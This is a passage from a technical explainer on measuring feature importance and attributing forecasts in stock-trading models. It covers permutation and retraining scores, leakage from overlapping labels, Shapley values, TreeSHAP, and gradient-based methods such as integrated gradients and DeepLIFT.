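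Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more extreme example in a standard dataset of Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interactions, shuffling the feature for large-lot zoning added about 220 to the average squared error. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been much more accurate than using the model on the shuffled data. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected because its forecasts are averages of training prices and so stay within the range of those prices, even for an implausible house. This gives trading firms that use random forests some protection, but the simulations by Hooker and Mentch show that the feature ranking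 can still be wrong.

A restricted shuffle predicts the feature from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. A stock that had fallen 60% in twelve months would then receive a six-month return that is realistic for such a stock. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert all values to positions on a bell curve, which keeps the shuffled values within the observed range. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed an earlier version for forests. These methods need a good model of how each feature depends on the others, and building one for 1,000 features is a large project in itself.

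Restricting the shuffle also means that the score measures only what the feature adds to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated the correct scores. For the two related features, the correct restricted score was 0.167 when they were uncorrelated and 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9, even though their weights in the formula stayed the same.

This matters if a firm tells a supervisor that its model ignores a feature. If the feature is an exact copy of another, a restricted shuffle cannot change it, so it scores zero even if the model uses it heavily. An ordinary shuffle creates strange combinations, but they do no harm here, and it would reveal the dependence as long as the validator checks whether the forecasts change, not only whether they get worse.

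### Training new models

Drop-and-retrain importance avoids strange combinations altogether. The developer deletes the feature, trains a new model on the remaining ones and compares the two models on the same test data:

drop-and-retrain importance = average loss of the model trained without the feature − average loss of the original model

Hooker and Mentch also describe a variant that shuffles the feature instead of deleting it before retraining, so both models have the same number of inputs.

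A model retrained without a feature can make up for it with related ones. In a linear regression, the feature's score is b² times the variance of the part of the feature that the others cannot predict, where b is its coefficient. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance of each is left, so each scores about a fifth of what it would if they were unrelated, an example of the substitution effect. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the model. The original forest may have relied on temperature, while the retrained one could get similar information from features such as the season, so the low ranking does not prove that the first one was wrong.

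For single-feature importance, the developer trains one model per feature, using nothing else:

single-feature importance = average loss of a forecast that uses no features − average loss of a model trained on the feature alone

Scoring each feature alone gives full credit to both of two nearly identical features, but it cannot detect interactions. Suppose high momentum predicts gains for calm stocks and equally large losses for volatile ones, and the two groups are the same size. Momentum and volatility would each score zero, although together they forecast well. This is a serious weakness for trading models, because Gu and colleagues attributed the advantage of trees and neural networks to interactions.

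The costs differ greatly for a firm with 1,000 features that tests its model on ten separate periods and shuffles each feature 100 times:

| Score | Work beyond training and testing the original model | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Split importance | Almost none | Splits on the feature improved the fit to the training data |
| Permutation importance | 100,000 new sets of forecasts for each period, but no training | The finished model forecasts worse when the feature is scrambled |
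| Drop-and-retrain importance | 10,000 training runs with 999 features each | The other features cannot replace this one |
| Single-feature importance | 10,000 training runs with one feature each | The feature can forecast without help |

Permutation importance is usually the most relevant score for a validator because it describes the model the firm wants to use. Drop-and-retrain and single-feature importance give more information about the data, which is useful to a developer deciding which features to buy or keep.

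### Labels that overlap in time

All these scores except split importance are normally measured on data the model has not seen, which is hard to arrange with market data. A common method is cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five blocks, trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every block has been the test block.

Suppose the developer of the stock-ranking model collects features every day instead of once a month to get more training cases. The label is still the return over the next 20 trading days, so Monday's and Tuesday's labels share 19 of their 20 days. López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, compares this to a laboratory where blood from each tube has spilled into the next nine. By his measure, each label counts as about a twentieth of an independent one, so the roughly 2,500 labels per stock from ten years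 of daily data count as about 125 independent labels.

The overlap also leaks information from the training data into the test data. If Monday is in the training data and Tuesday is in the test data, the model was trained on nearly the right answer for Tuesday and can predict it by matching Tuesday's features to Monday's. A slow-moving feature such as twelve-month momentum makes this matching easy because it barely changes overnight, so it can get a high permutation score even if it has no relation to future returns.

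López de Prado's solution has two parts. Purging removes every training case whose label overlaps in time with a label in the test block. An embargo also removes the training cases that come shortly after the test block, because market data often resemble those of the preceding days. He suggests an embargo of about 1% of the data. If the test block runs from day 1,001 to day 1,500 of the 2,500, purging removes 19 days on each side, and the embargo removes another 25. This leaves more than 1,900 of the 2,000 days outside the test block for training.

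He writes that 1% is often enough to prevent all leakage, but this is doubtful for features with a long memory. According to *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), leakage is close to zero only if the embargo lasts at least as long as the dependence in the data. Twelve-month momentum covers about 250 days, so with an embargo of 25 days, many later training cases still have momentum values that include returns from the test block. A validator could lengthen the embargo to 250 days and see whether the ranking of the features changes.

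Cross-validation is least reliable when the software assigns days to blocks at random, because nearly every test day then has a close neighbour in the training data. With unbroken blocks, only test days near the edges do. The same problem arises when developers score a random forest's features on the cases that each tree left out. Those cases are also chosen at random, so with daily data and 20-day labels they are not really unseen. This affects both the usual permutation score for forests and the correction by Li and colleagues.

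Walk-forward testing trains only on data from before each test period. The open-source package fynance, for example, trains the model once per period, shuffles each feature only within the test window and averages the scores over periods and repetitions. López de Prado objects that this tests only one historical sequence and that the earliest models have little data to learn from. Purged cross-validation uses the data more fully, but most of its models train partly on data from after the test period, so no firm could have traded with them during that period. Walk-forward scores are therefore better evidence of whether a feature would have helped the firm in practice.

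### López de Prado's case for importance before backtesting

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past data. López de Prado considers it a mistake to use backtests to find strategies. Researchers typically run a model, look at the simulated profit, adjust something and try again until the result looks good. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 worthless strategies will pass by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. His formula for the best of many trials implies that the most successful of 20 worthless strategies will look about 1.9 standard errors better than zero, just short of the usual minimum of two.

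He proposes studying feature importance instead. Once a model forecasts well in cross-validation, the researcher finds out which features are responsible, then asks whether they matter all the time or only in certain conditions, and whether they also work for other assets. The answers may suggest a theory, which the researcher tests on new data. He concludes that "feature importance is a research tool, and backtesting is not". In his later book for Cambridge University Press, he goes further and argues that only a theory can identify the cause that makes a strategy profitable.

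Importance scores give a validator more to check than a backtest, which produces one profit figure and few clues about why the strategy worked. If the scores show that the stock-ranking model depends on the bid-ask spread, the validator can test whether the spread also forecasts returns in Japan, or whether the effect disappears among large companies. A pattern that arose by chance will usually fail some of these checks.

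But repeated trials are a problem for importance scores too. If a firm scores 1,000 useless features and tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will pass. López de Prado's procedure also begins with a model that performs well in cross-validation. A researcher who tries 20 models before finding one has made the same mistake as one who runs 20 backtests to find a good result, and the importance scores will describe a model that did well by chance.

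Using the scores to choose features can also bias a backtest. If the developer selects the best 20 of 1,000 features on all the data and then runs a backtest on the same data, the test is no longer out-of-sample, even if the final model is trained only on earlier years. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites 2002 work on gene data by Ambroise and McLachlan, which showed that choosing features this way before cross-validation severely biases error estimates. To avoid this, the developer has to repeat the selection within each training period, using only that period's data.

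The argument therefore holds only if the firm keeps data that nobody has used for importance scores or backtests, and records how many models and features it tried. López de Prado would probably agree, since he asks for an independent dataset to test the theory. His demand for a theory is harder to meet. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, published a commentary arguing, in reply to a later article of his, that most investment research falls somewhere between simple correlation and a fully specified cause. A validator who rejected every model without a complete causal theory would approve very few.

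### A check against chance

A developer can find out how high the importance scores would be if the features had no connection with returns. The developer shuffles the labels, so that features from one date are paired with returns from another, then retrains the model with the same settings and recalculates the scores. Any score in this run is due to chance. After many such runs, the developer can compare each feature's real score with its range of chance scores.

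p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled runs)

Suppose the bid-ask spread has a score of 0.09 and scores at least that high in 9 of 199 shuffled runs. Then p = 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05, which is weak evidence that the spread is useful. The check is especially helpful for split importance, where useless features score above zero. Volatility will also score high in the shuffled runs because it has many distinct values, so the comparison removes most of the advantage this gives it. A feature can still pass just because it resembles a useful one, and if the real scores come from training data, a pass shows a relationship in those data but not that the relationship will last.

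With market data, the developer should move labels in blocks of several months and keep the returns of all stocks on a given date together, rather than shuffle each label separately. Separate shuffling would break up the overlap between neighbouring labels and the tendency of stocks to move together, both of which help a model find false patterns. The chance scores would then be too low, and the real scores would look too impressive.

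The main drawback is computing time, because every shuffle requires training a new model. If training takes ten minutes, 199 runs take about 33 hours. A faster substitute is to add a column of random numbers as an extra feature. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) divides each permutation score by the score of such a noise feature, so a value of 1 means the feature is no better than noise. A single random column is a rough guide, though, because its score depends on luck and its values don't change slowly the way momentum does.

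Nembrini and colleagues use a different shortcut for data with thousands of features. With a corrected score such as theirs, useless features score below zero about as often as above it, and by similar amounts. The researcher can therefore train just one forest and use the negative scores to estimate how high a useless feature could score by luck. This could work for a firm with 1,000 features, but not for the stock-ranking model, which might have no negative scores.

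A firm that tests many features also needs a stricter test than a separate p-value for each one. The developer can divide each feature's score by its average across the shuffled runs, so that many-valued features do not dominate, and then record the highest result in each shuffled run. A feature passes only if its score on the unshuffled data, divided by the same average, exceeds 95% of these maximums. If 1,000 features are useless, about 50 would pass separate tests at the 5% level, but the chance that even one passes this stricter test is about 5%.

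## Dividing a forecast among its inputs with Shapley values

Permutation importance describes the stock-ranking model as a whole, so a compliance officer who asks about a single trade needs a method that attributes the forecast behind that trade to its input features. The usual method is the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the forecast.

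### Averaging over every order

Suppose a model forecasts that a stock will beat the benchmark by 1% if it has high momentum and a low spread, and forecasts 0 otherwise. Each condition holds for half of all stocks, independently of the other, so both hold for a quarter of them. The average forecast, called the baseline, is therefore 0.25%. For a stock that meets both conditions, the attribution has to account for the remaining 0.75 percentage points.

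One way to do this is to reveal the features one at a time. Someone who learns only that momentum is high should expect a forecast of 0.5%, because half of such stocks also have a low spread. Learning that the spread is low then raises the forecast to 1%. Momentum gets 0.25 points in this order and the spread gets 0.5, while the opposite order swaps these amounts. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so each feature gets 0.375 points. Adding these to the 0.25% expected before either feature is known gives the full forecast of 1%.

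The model forecasts 0% for a stock with high momentum and a wide spread. The same calculation gives momentum +0.125 percentage points and the spread −0.375, which together account for the difference from the baseline of 0.25%.

With more features, the general formula is:

Shapley value of a feature = sum, over every set S of the other features, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S plus the feature) − v(S)]

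M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the expected forecast when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before the feature being scored. The stock-ranking model's four features can be ordered in 24 ways. For twelve-month momentum, the empty set and the set of all three other features each have a weight of 1/4, and the six sets of one or two other features each have a weight of 1/12.

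Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, or axioms, that only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

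Linearity is the least obvious of these axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls a version of it "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and dummy axioms. The paper also gives an example in which the Shapley value is uninformative. Suppose a forecast is momentum multiplied by volatility, where the two are unrelated and each is measured as a distance from its average. A stock with momentum of 3 and volatility of 0.1 has a forecast of 0.3, and each feature gets 0.15, even though only momentum is unusual. The equal split is defensible because the forecast would be zero if either feature were at its average, but the feature values better show what is unusual about the stock.

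### SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". An older method retrained the model on every possible set of features to measure what each one added. SHAP keeps the finished model and estimates what it would forecast, on average, if some of the features were unknown. Lundberg and Lee also emphasised a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, its attribution should not fall.

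The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, from 16 for four features to more than 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It works for any model the firm can run, but two runs can give different attributions for the same trade because they can sample different sets.

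LIME is the main alternative for explaining single forecasts. It creates altered versions of the stock's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula that gives the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The user chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Lundberg and Lee point out that the usual choices are rules of thumb, so the attributions may not add up to the forecast. Aas and colleagues add that the two methods use different baselines. For a volatile stock, SHAP explains why the score differs from the average for all stocks, while LIME explains why it differs from the average for similar ones.

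### Exact values for tree ensembles

Tree ensembles allow a shortcut called TreeSHAP. A tree with eight leaves can make only eight forecasts, and a stock's path through the tree depends only on the features tested on that path. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all feature sets would lead to each leaf. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results for all the trees. The work grows with the number of trees × the number of leaves × the square of the depth. For 300 trees with eight leaves and a depth of three, that is 300 × 8 × 9 = 21,600 units of work, however many features the firm supplies.

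TreeSHAP has no sampling error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of computing to produce similarly precise results for a kidney disease dataset with 333 features.

However, TreeSHAP has two versions, and they can give different "exact" answers. When the path-dependent version reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The interventional version replaces the unknown features with the values of each stock in a background set of real observations, one stock at a time, and averages the forecasts.

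The difference matters when features are related. Suppose that of 100 training stocks, 40 have both high momentum and a low spread, 40 have neither, 10 have only high momentum and 10 have only a low spread. The model still forecasts 1% only for stocks with both, so the average forecast is now 0.4%. With these 100 stocks as background data, the interventional version gives momentum and the spread 0.3 percentage points each for a stock that has both.

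If the tree splits on momentum first, the path-dependent version gives momentum 0.45 points and the spread only 0.15. If the tree splits on the spread first, the spread gets 0.45 and momentum 0.15, although both trees make the same forecast for every stock. This happens because, when only the spread is known, the momentum-first tree weights its two branches equally, even though 80% of the stocks with a low spread have high momentum.

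*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the general problem, which is that path-dependent attributions depend on how the training algorithm built the trees, while interventional ones depend only on the model's inputs and outputs and the background data. In a large ensemble, some trees will split on momentum first and others on the spread, which may reduce the distortion, but this is not guaranteed. The interventional version was the default in the standard software in 2023, but users can change it with a single setting, so a firm's report should still name the version used.

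### From attributions to a ranking

To turn attributions into feature importance, developers usually calculate them for many stocks and average their sizes, ignoring the signs:

SHAP importance of a feature = average over all stocks of the absolute value of its attribution

In the original example with independent conditions, momentum's attribution is +0.375 or +0.125 points for stocks with high momentum and −0.375 or −0.125 points for the others, depending on the spread. These attributions average zero, but their average absolute value is 0.25 points.

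This average can hide rare but large effects. A feature that moves the forecasts of 1% of stocks by two points gets the same importance, 0.02, as one that moves every forecast by 0.02 points. Lundberg and colleagues found that in a model predicting deaths among 14,407 people, some medical measurements had low average importance but mattered greatly for a few individuals. They recommend plotting every attribution as a dot instead of showing only averages. This is good advice for a firm that trades only the top 50 and bottom 50 stocks, because a feature with low average importance may still determine which stocks reach the top 50.

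Unlike permutation importance, SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the forecasts, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If the model has overfitted to volatility, volatility can have a high SHAP importance even though shuffling it on new data doesn't reduce accuracy.

To address this, Lundberg and colleagues also divided the model's error among the features. In a test with hospital data, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the records. The mistake was not visible in the model's overall error, but it clearly changed the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms. A trading firm could use the same method to detect a fault in its spread data, though it would have to wait 20 trading days to learn each forecast's error.

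A single number per feature also hides interactions, which TreeSHAP can report separately. In the original example, the 0.75 points above the baseline consist of 0.25 for momentum alone, 0.25 for the spread alone and 0.25 for their combination. Ordinary SHAP values split the combination's 0.25 equally between the two features.

### What it means to leave a feature out

A trained model needs a value for every input, so it can't run with one left out. Every Shapley method therefore has to define what the model would forecast if an input were unknown, and that definition can change how much credit each input gets.

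*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a small example. In trading terms, suppose a firm buys the same momentum indicator from two vendors, A and B, whose data are always identical. The model reads only A. It forecasts 1% for the half of stocks where A is high and 0 for the rest. For a stock with high momentum, the attributions must add up to 0.5 percentage points, the difference between its 1% forecast and the 0.5% average.

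The conditional definition fills in unknown features with values that are realistic given the known ones. If B is high, A must be high too, so knowing B alone raises the expected forecast to 1%. A and B are equally informative, so they get 0.25 points each. The interventional definition ignores this connection and draws A at random from all stocks even when B is known to be high. The average forecast then stays at 0.5%, so B gets nothing and A gets the full 0.5 points.

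The two definitions agree when features are independent, but otherwise the conditional definition can hide what a model does. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a hiring model for a moving company that accepts every man and rejects every woman. In their invented data, most of the men and none of the women are good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, conditional attributions give equal credit to his sex and his lifting ability, although the model never uses lifting ability. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the company hires partly on merit.

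### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations but approximated them with the interventional calculation because it is easier. Later researchers disagreed about whether to correct the definition or the calculation.

Aas and colleagues wanted to approximate the conditional definition more accurately. The interventional calculation pairs feature values that never occur together, and they warn that its explanations can be very wrong. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, all their conditional methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Because they measured accuracy against the true conditional values, the simulation shows that Kernel SHAP estimates those values poorly when features are related, but it doesn't test whether those values are the right explanation.

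Janzing and colleagues argue instead that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong. In their view, a model's inputs cause its output. Momentum and volatility may be related in the market, but a person can give the model any two values and see what it forecasts. To find out what one input does, one should change it while holding the others fixed.

Both choices have serious problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the decision a "catch-22". The conditional definition requires knowing how every set of features relates to the rest, and ten features form 1,024 sets. It also makes the attributions depend on what counts as a separate feature. Suppose the firm adds an exact copy of the spread to the original example. The forecasts do not change, but momentum's attribution rises from 0.375 to 0.417 points, while the two copies of the spread get 0.167 each, or 0.333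 together.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe another difficulty, which arises when each of an observation's values is unique in the data. If only one stock has momentum of exactly 30.17%, that number alone identifies the stock and therefore its forecast. Its volatility and spread are also unique and identify it equally well, so all the features get equal credit regardless of what the model does. To avoid this, the developer has to treat similar values as equal, and the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

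The interventional definition avoids these problems but, like ordinary shuffling, relies on the model's forecasts for unrealistic stocks. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who built models that discriminated against real people. These models behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither definition is wrong, because they serve different purposes. Their first test used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and then set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This illustrates what being true to the model means, but the result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model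 like theirs, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average.

For their other test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a related group and leave out the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out. Preparing these attributions took six hours, but the researchers got similar results in seconds by training a model that spreads its weights over related genes.

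Like the gene researchers, a developer who wants to know which features carry information about returns may prefer conditional attributions. A validator usually asks which inputs the approved model uses and why it made a particular forecast. The interventional definition is better for those questions because it always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. The validator should also check how many of the artificial stocks are implausible, especially for a neural network or a regression, whose forecasts can become extreme for unusual inputs.

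Conditional attributions can still help a validator look for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional method still gave body mass index credit because it was related to features the model used. If a firm says its model does not use company size, a similar result would suggest that size affects the forecasts through the bid-ask spread. Checking the correlation between company size and the forecasts might reveal the same thing with much less work.

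Researchers have not settled which definition to use. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes connecting the two by splitting the Shapley value to show separately the roles of the model and of the relationships between features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting attributions, still presents the two positions as opposed and describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in this kind of analysis.

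### Choosing the background data

A validator who chooses the interventional definition still has to choose the background data. Suppose the model again forecasts 1% for a stock with high momentum and a low spread. In both a calm year and a crisis year, half of all stocks have high momentum, regardless of their spreads. In the calm year, 90% of stocks have a low spread. In the crisis year, buyers and sellers are scarce and only 10% do. The attributions for the same trade are very different:

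| Background data | Average forecast | Momentum | Spread | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 0.45% | +0.475 | +0.075 | 1% |
| Crisis year | 0.05% | +0.275 | +0.675 | 1% |

Compared with the calm year, the stock stands out mainly for its momentum, since almost every stock has a low spread. Compared with the crisis year, its low spread is rare and gets most of the credit. Both answers are correct, and more computation would not make them agree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that different background data define different Shapley values, so choosing the background data is part of defining the question.

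Merrick and Taly therefore recommend choosing the comparison deliberately. They studied a loan model that had rejected an applicant with a high income. When they compared this applicant with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the attributions rose to between 0.02 and 0.03, out of a predicted risk of 0.28. The second comparison is closer to what a rejected applicant would want to know. Similarly, if a supervisor asks why the model bought one stock instead of another, the background could consist of the stocks that narrowly missed the top 50.

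Averaging over the background can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a forecast of 210. But when they compared the forecast with one background case at a time, the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of these comparisons. It raised the forecast compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others.

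The size of the background matters too. With 100 randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's attribution ran from −36 to 15, so even the attribution's sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. A firm could easily calculate this interval from the spread of the attributions across background cases and include it in its report.

*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of background data as a minor matter if the background resembles the model's training data. That condition often fails in markets, where a crisis can change the typical spread within weeks. A firm that explains each month's trades against that month's stocks will see the attributions move even if the model has not changed. To find out whether the model has changed since approval, the validator should explain both versions' forecasts for the same stocks, using the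 same background data.

### What the axioms guarantee

Once the firm has fixed the model, the definition of an absent feature and the background data, only one set of attributions satisfies the Shapley axioms. These attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, which a validator can check with simple arithmetic. But the check cannot show whether the firm chose a suitable definition or background data, because the attributions add up for every choice.

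The axioms also apply to v, the expected forecast for each set of known features, not directly to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional attributions also gave credit to the other seven. This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because knowing any of those seven features changes the expected forecast. With the interventional definition, the axiom means what most readers would assume, that a feature the model never uses gets zero credit.

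Even then, a nonzero attribution doesn't mean that the forecast depended on the feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output. For the stock with high momentum and a wide spread, the spread alone guarantees a forecast of 0, so momentum is irrelevant in this sense, yet its attribution is +0.125 points. This objection is strong if the validator wants to know what guaranteed the forecast. It is weaker if the validator wants to know why the forecast differs from the average, because high momentum does make a forecast of 1% more likely before the spread is known.

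Attributions also don't predict what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score that rises with a feature up to a point and then falls. At the peak, the feature has a large positive attribution, but any further increase would lower the score. So if momentum contributed 0.4 points to a stock's forecast, the compliance officer cannot assume the model would have bought more after another month of gains. To find out, someone has to run the model again with a higher momentum value.

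## Attributing the output of a neural network

TreeSHAP is fast because each tree can make only a few different forecasts. A neural network has no leaves, but software can calculate its gradients, which measure how fast the forecast for any stock would change if one input moved slightly. Training relies on the same calculation, so a firm that builds networks already has the tools. Gradient methods usually need much less computation than Kernel SHAP, but they require access to the network's weights, which a vendor may refuse to share.

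### Adding up gradients

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. In a linear regression this is the coefficient times the feature, which analysts often inspect anyway. In a network, the resulting attributions can fail to add up to the forecast. Suppose a network's forecast is momentum − 1 − spread, or 0 if that total is negative. A stock with momentum of 3 and a spread of 1 has a forecast of 1. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the attributions are 3 for momentum and −1 for the spread, which add up to 2, twice the forecast.

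The method can also miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit even though the output depends only on it.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input and moves to the actual input in a straight line, averaging the gradients along the way:

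integrated gradient of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the forecast, x is the stock's inputs, b is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the path covered. With a baseline of zero for both features in the example, momentum is 3α and the spread is α, so the total is 2α − 1, which becomes positive only after the halfway point. The gradients are therefore zero for the first half of the path, then 1 for momentum and −1 for the spread. The attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for momentum and 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 for the spread. These add up to 1, the difference between the stock's forecast and the baseline's.

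Shapley values with the same baseline give the same answer here, but the two methods can differ. Suppose a forecast equals the smaller of two signals, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first signal because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values give each signal half because neither raises the forecast without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies certain axioms, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

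### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT replaces the many small steps with one large one. It runs the network on the stock and on a reference input, then compares the two runs unit by unit. Under its basic rule, each unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in the total it receives. In the example, the total goes from −1 to 1 and the forecast from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. Momentum again gets 1.5 and the spread −0.5.

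A developer could build the same formula differently, with one unit that subtracts 1 from momentum and replaces a negative result with zero, and a second that subtracts the spread. The forecasts would be identical, but DeepLIFT would attribute 2 to momentum and −1 to the spread. Sundararajan and colleagues used this pair of networks to argue against the method. Retraining can change a network's weights while leaving its forecasts almost the same, so a validator who sees DeepLIFT attributions change should check whether the forecasts have changed too.

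Lundberg and Lee adapted DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values. The original justification for their method, Deep SHAP, assumed independent features and a linear network. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains why a single average reference is wrong for a nonlinear model and uses many references instead. Suppose a forecast is momentum − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Two reference stocks with momentum of 0 and 4 have forecasts of 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but a stock with their average momentum of 2 has a forecast of 1. For a stock with a forecast of 2, the attribution to momentum is therefore 0.5 if the software compares the stock with each reference and averages the results, but 1 if it compares the stock with the average reference.

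The costs for one forecast are:

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Nothing | One gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| DeepLIFT | A reference and a rule for each type of layer | A small, fixed number of runs |
| Deep SHAP | Background data and the same rules | DeepLIFT's cost for each background case |

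The range for integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who found that this many steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) confirms that DeepLIFT needs the same number of model evaluations however many features there are.

### When zero is an ordinary value

For images, researchers often use a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects. According to *TIMING* (2025), work on time series also typically sets the baseline to zero. But a zero return is itself information. It means that the price did not move, which can be remarkable if the rest of the market fell 10%. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the input's distance from the baseline, so an input equal to its baseline always gets zero credit, however the network uses it.

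In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) trained networks on trades in ten Nasdaq stocks during June 2024. Each network used the last 20 price changes and trade sizes to forecast the next price change, whether buyers or sellers would start the next trade, and how large that trade would be. The networks' predictions that buying or selling would continue were strongest when the last trade had not moved the price. A baseline of zero would have given the last return no credit in those cases, because that return was itself zero. Naviglio and Lillo avoided this problem by using Deep SHAP with a background sample of observations.

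Naviglio and Lillo also tested their explanation in a way that firms could copy. The attributions suggested that the effect of past trades levels off as the trades get larger, and that it depends on whether the price has just moved. They wrote a short formula with these two properties, and it forecast about as well as the networks and better than a linear model. A formula built on misleading attributions would probably have done worse. The networks had beaten the linear model at forecasting returns for nine of the ten stocks. The data covered only one month, so they cannot show whether these patterns last.

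A firm can also build the explanation into the network. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) describes a network that must predict economically meaningful signals as well as returns. This requirement conflicted with accuracy at short horizons but improved forecasts of annual returns.

Developers often standardise features by subtracting each one's average, so a baseline of zero represents a stock with average momentum and an average spread. Comparing against that stock is sensible, but it is different from comparing against a stock whose price did not move. The paper that introduced DeepLIFT, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), recommends asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A validator should ask the developer to answer this in the report and to repeat the calculation with at least one other baseline.

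### Dividing credit over features and days

The stock-ranking model receives twelve-month momentum as one number, while a sequence model receives a history of daily values and learns which days to use. *Trading with the Momentum Transformer* (Wood, Giegerich et al., 2021) tests one such model on 50 futures contracts. The model takes in eight features for every trading day of the past year: returns over five periods, from a day to a year, and three indicators that compare short-term and long-term price trends. That makes about 2,000 inputs for one trading decision. Many of these inputs are nearly identical. Today's one-year return, for example, covers almost the same days as yesterday's, so an attribution could assign the credit to either day.

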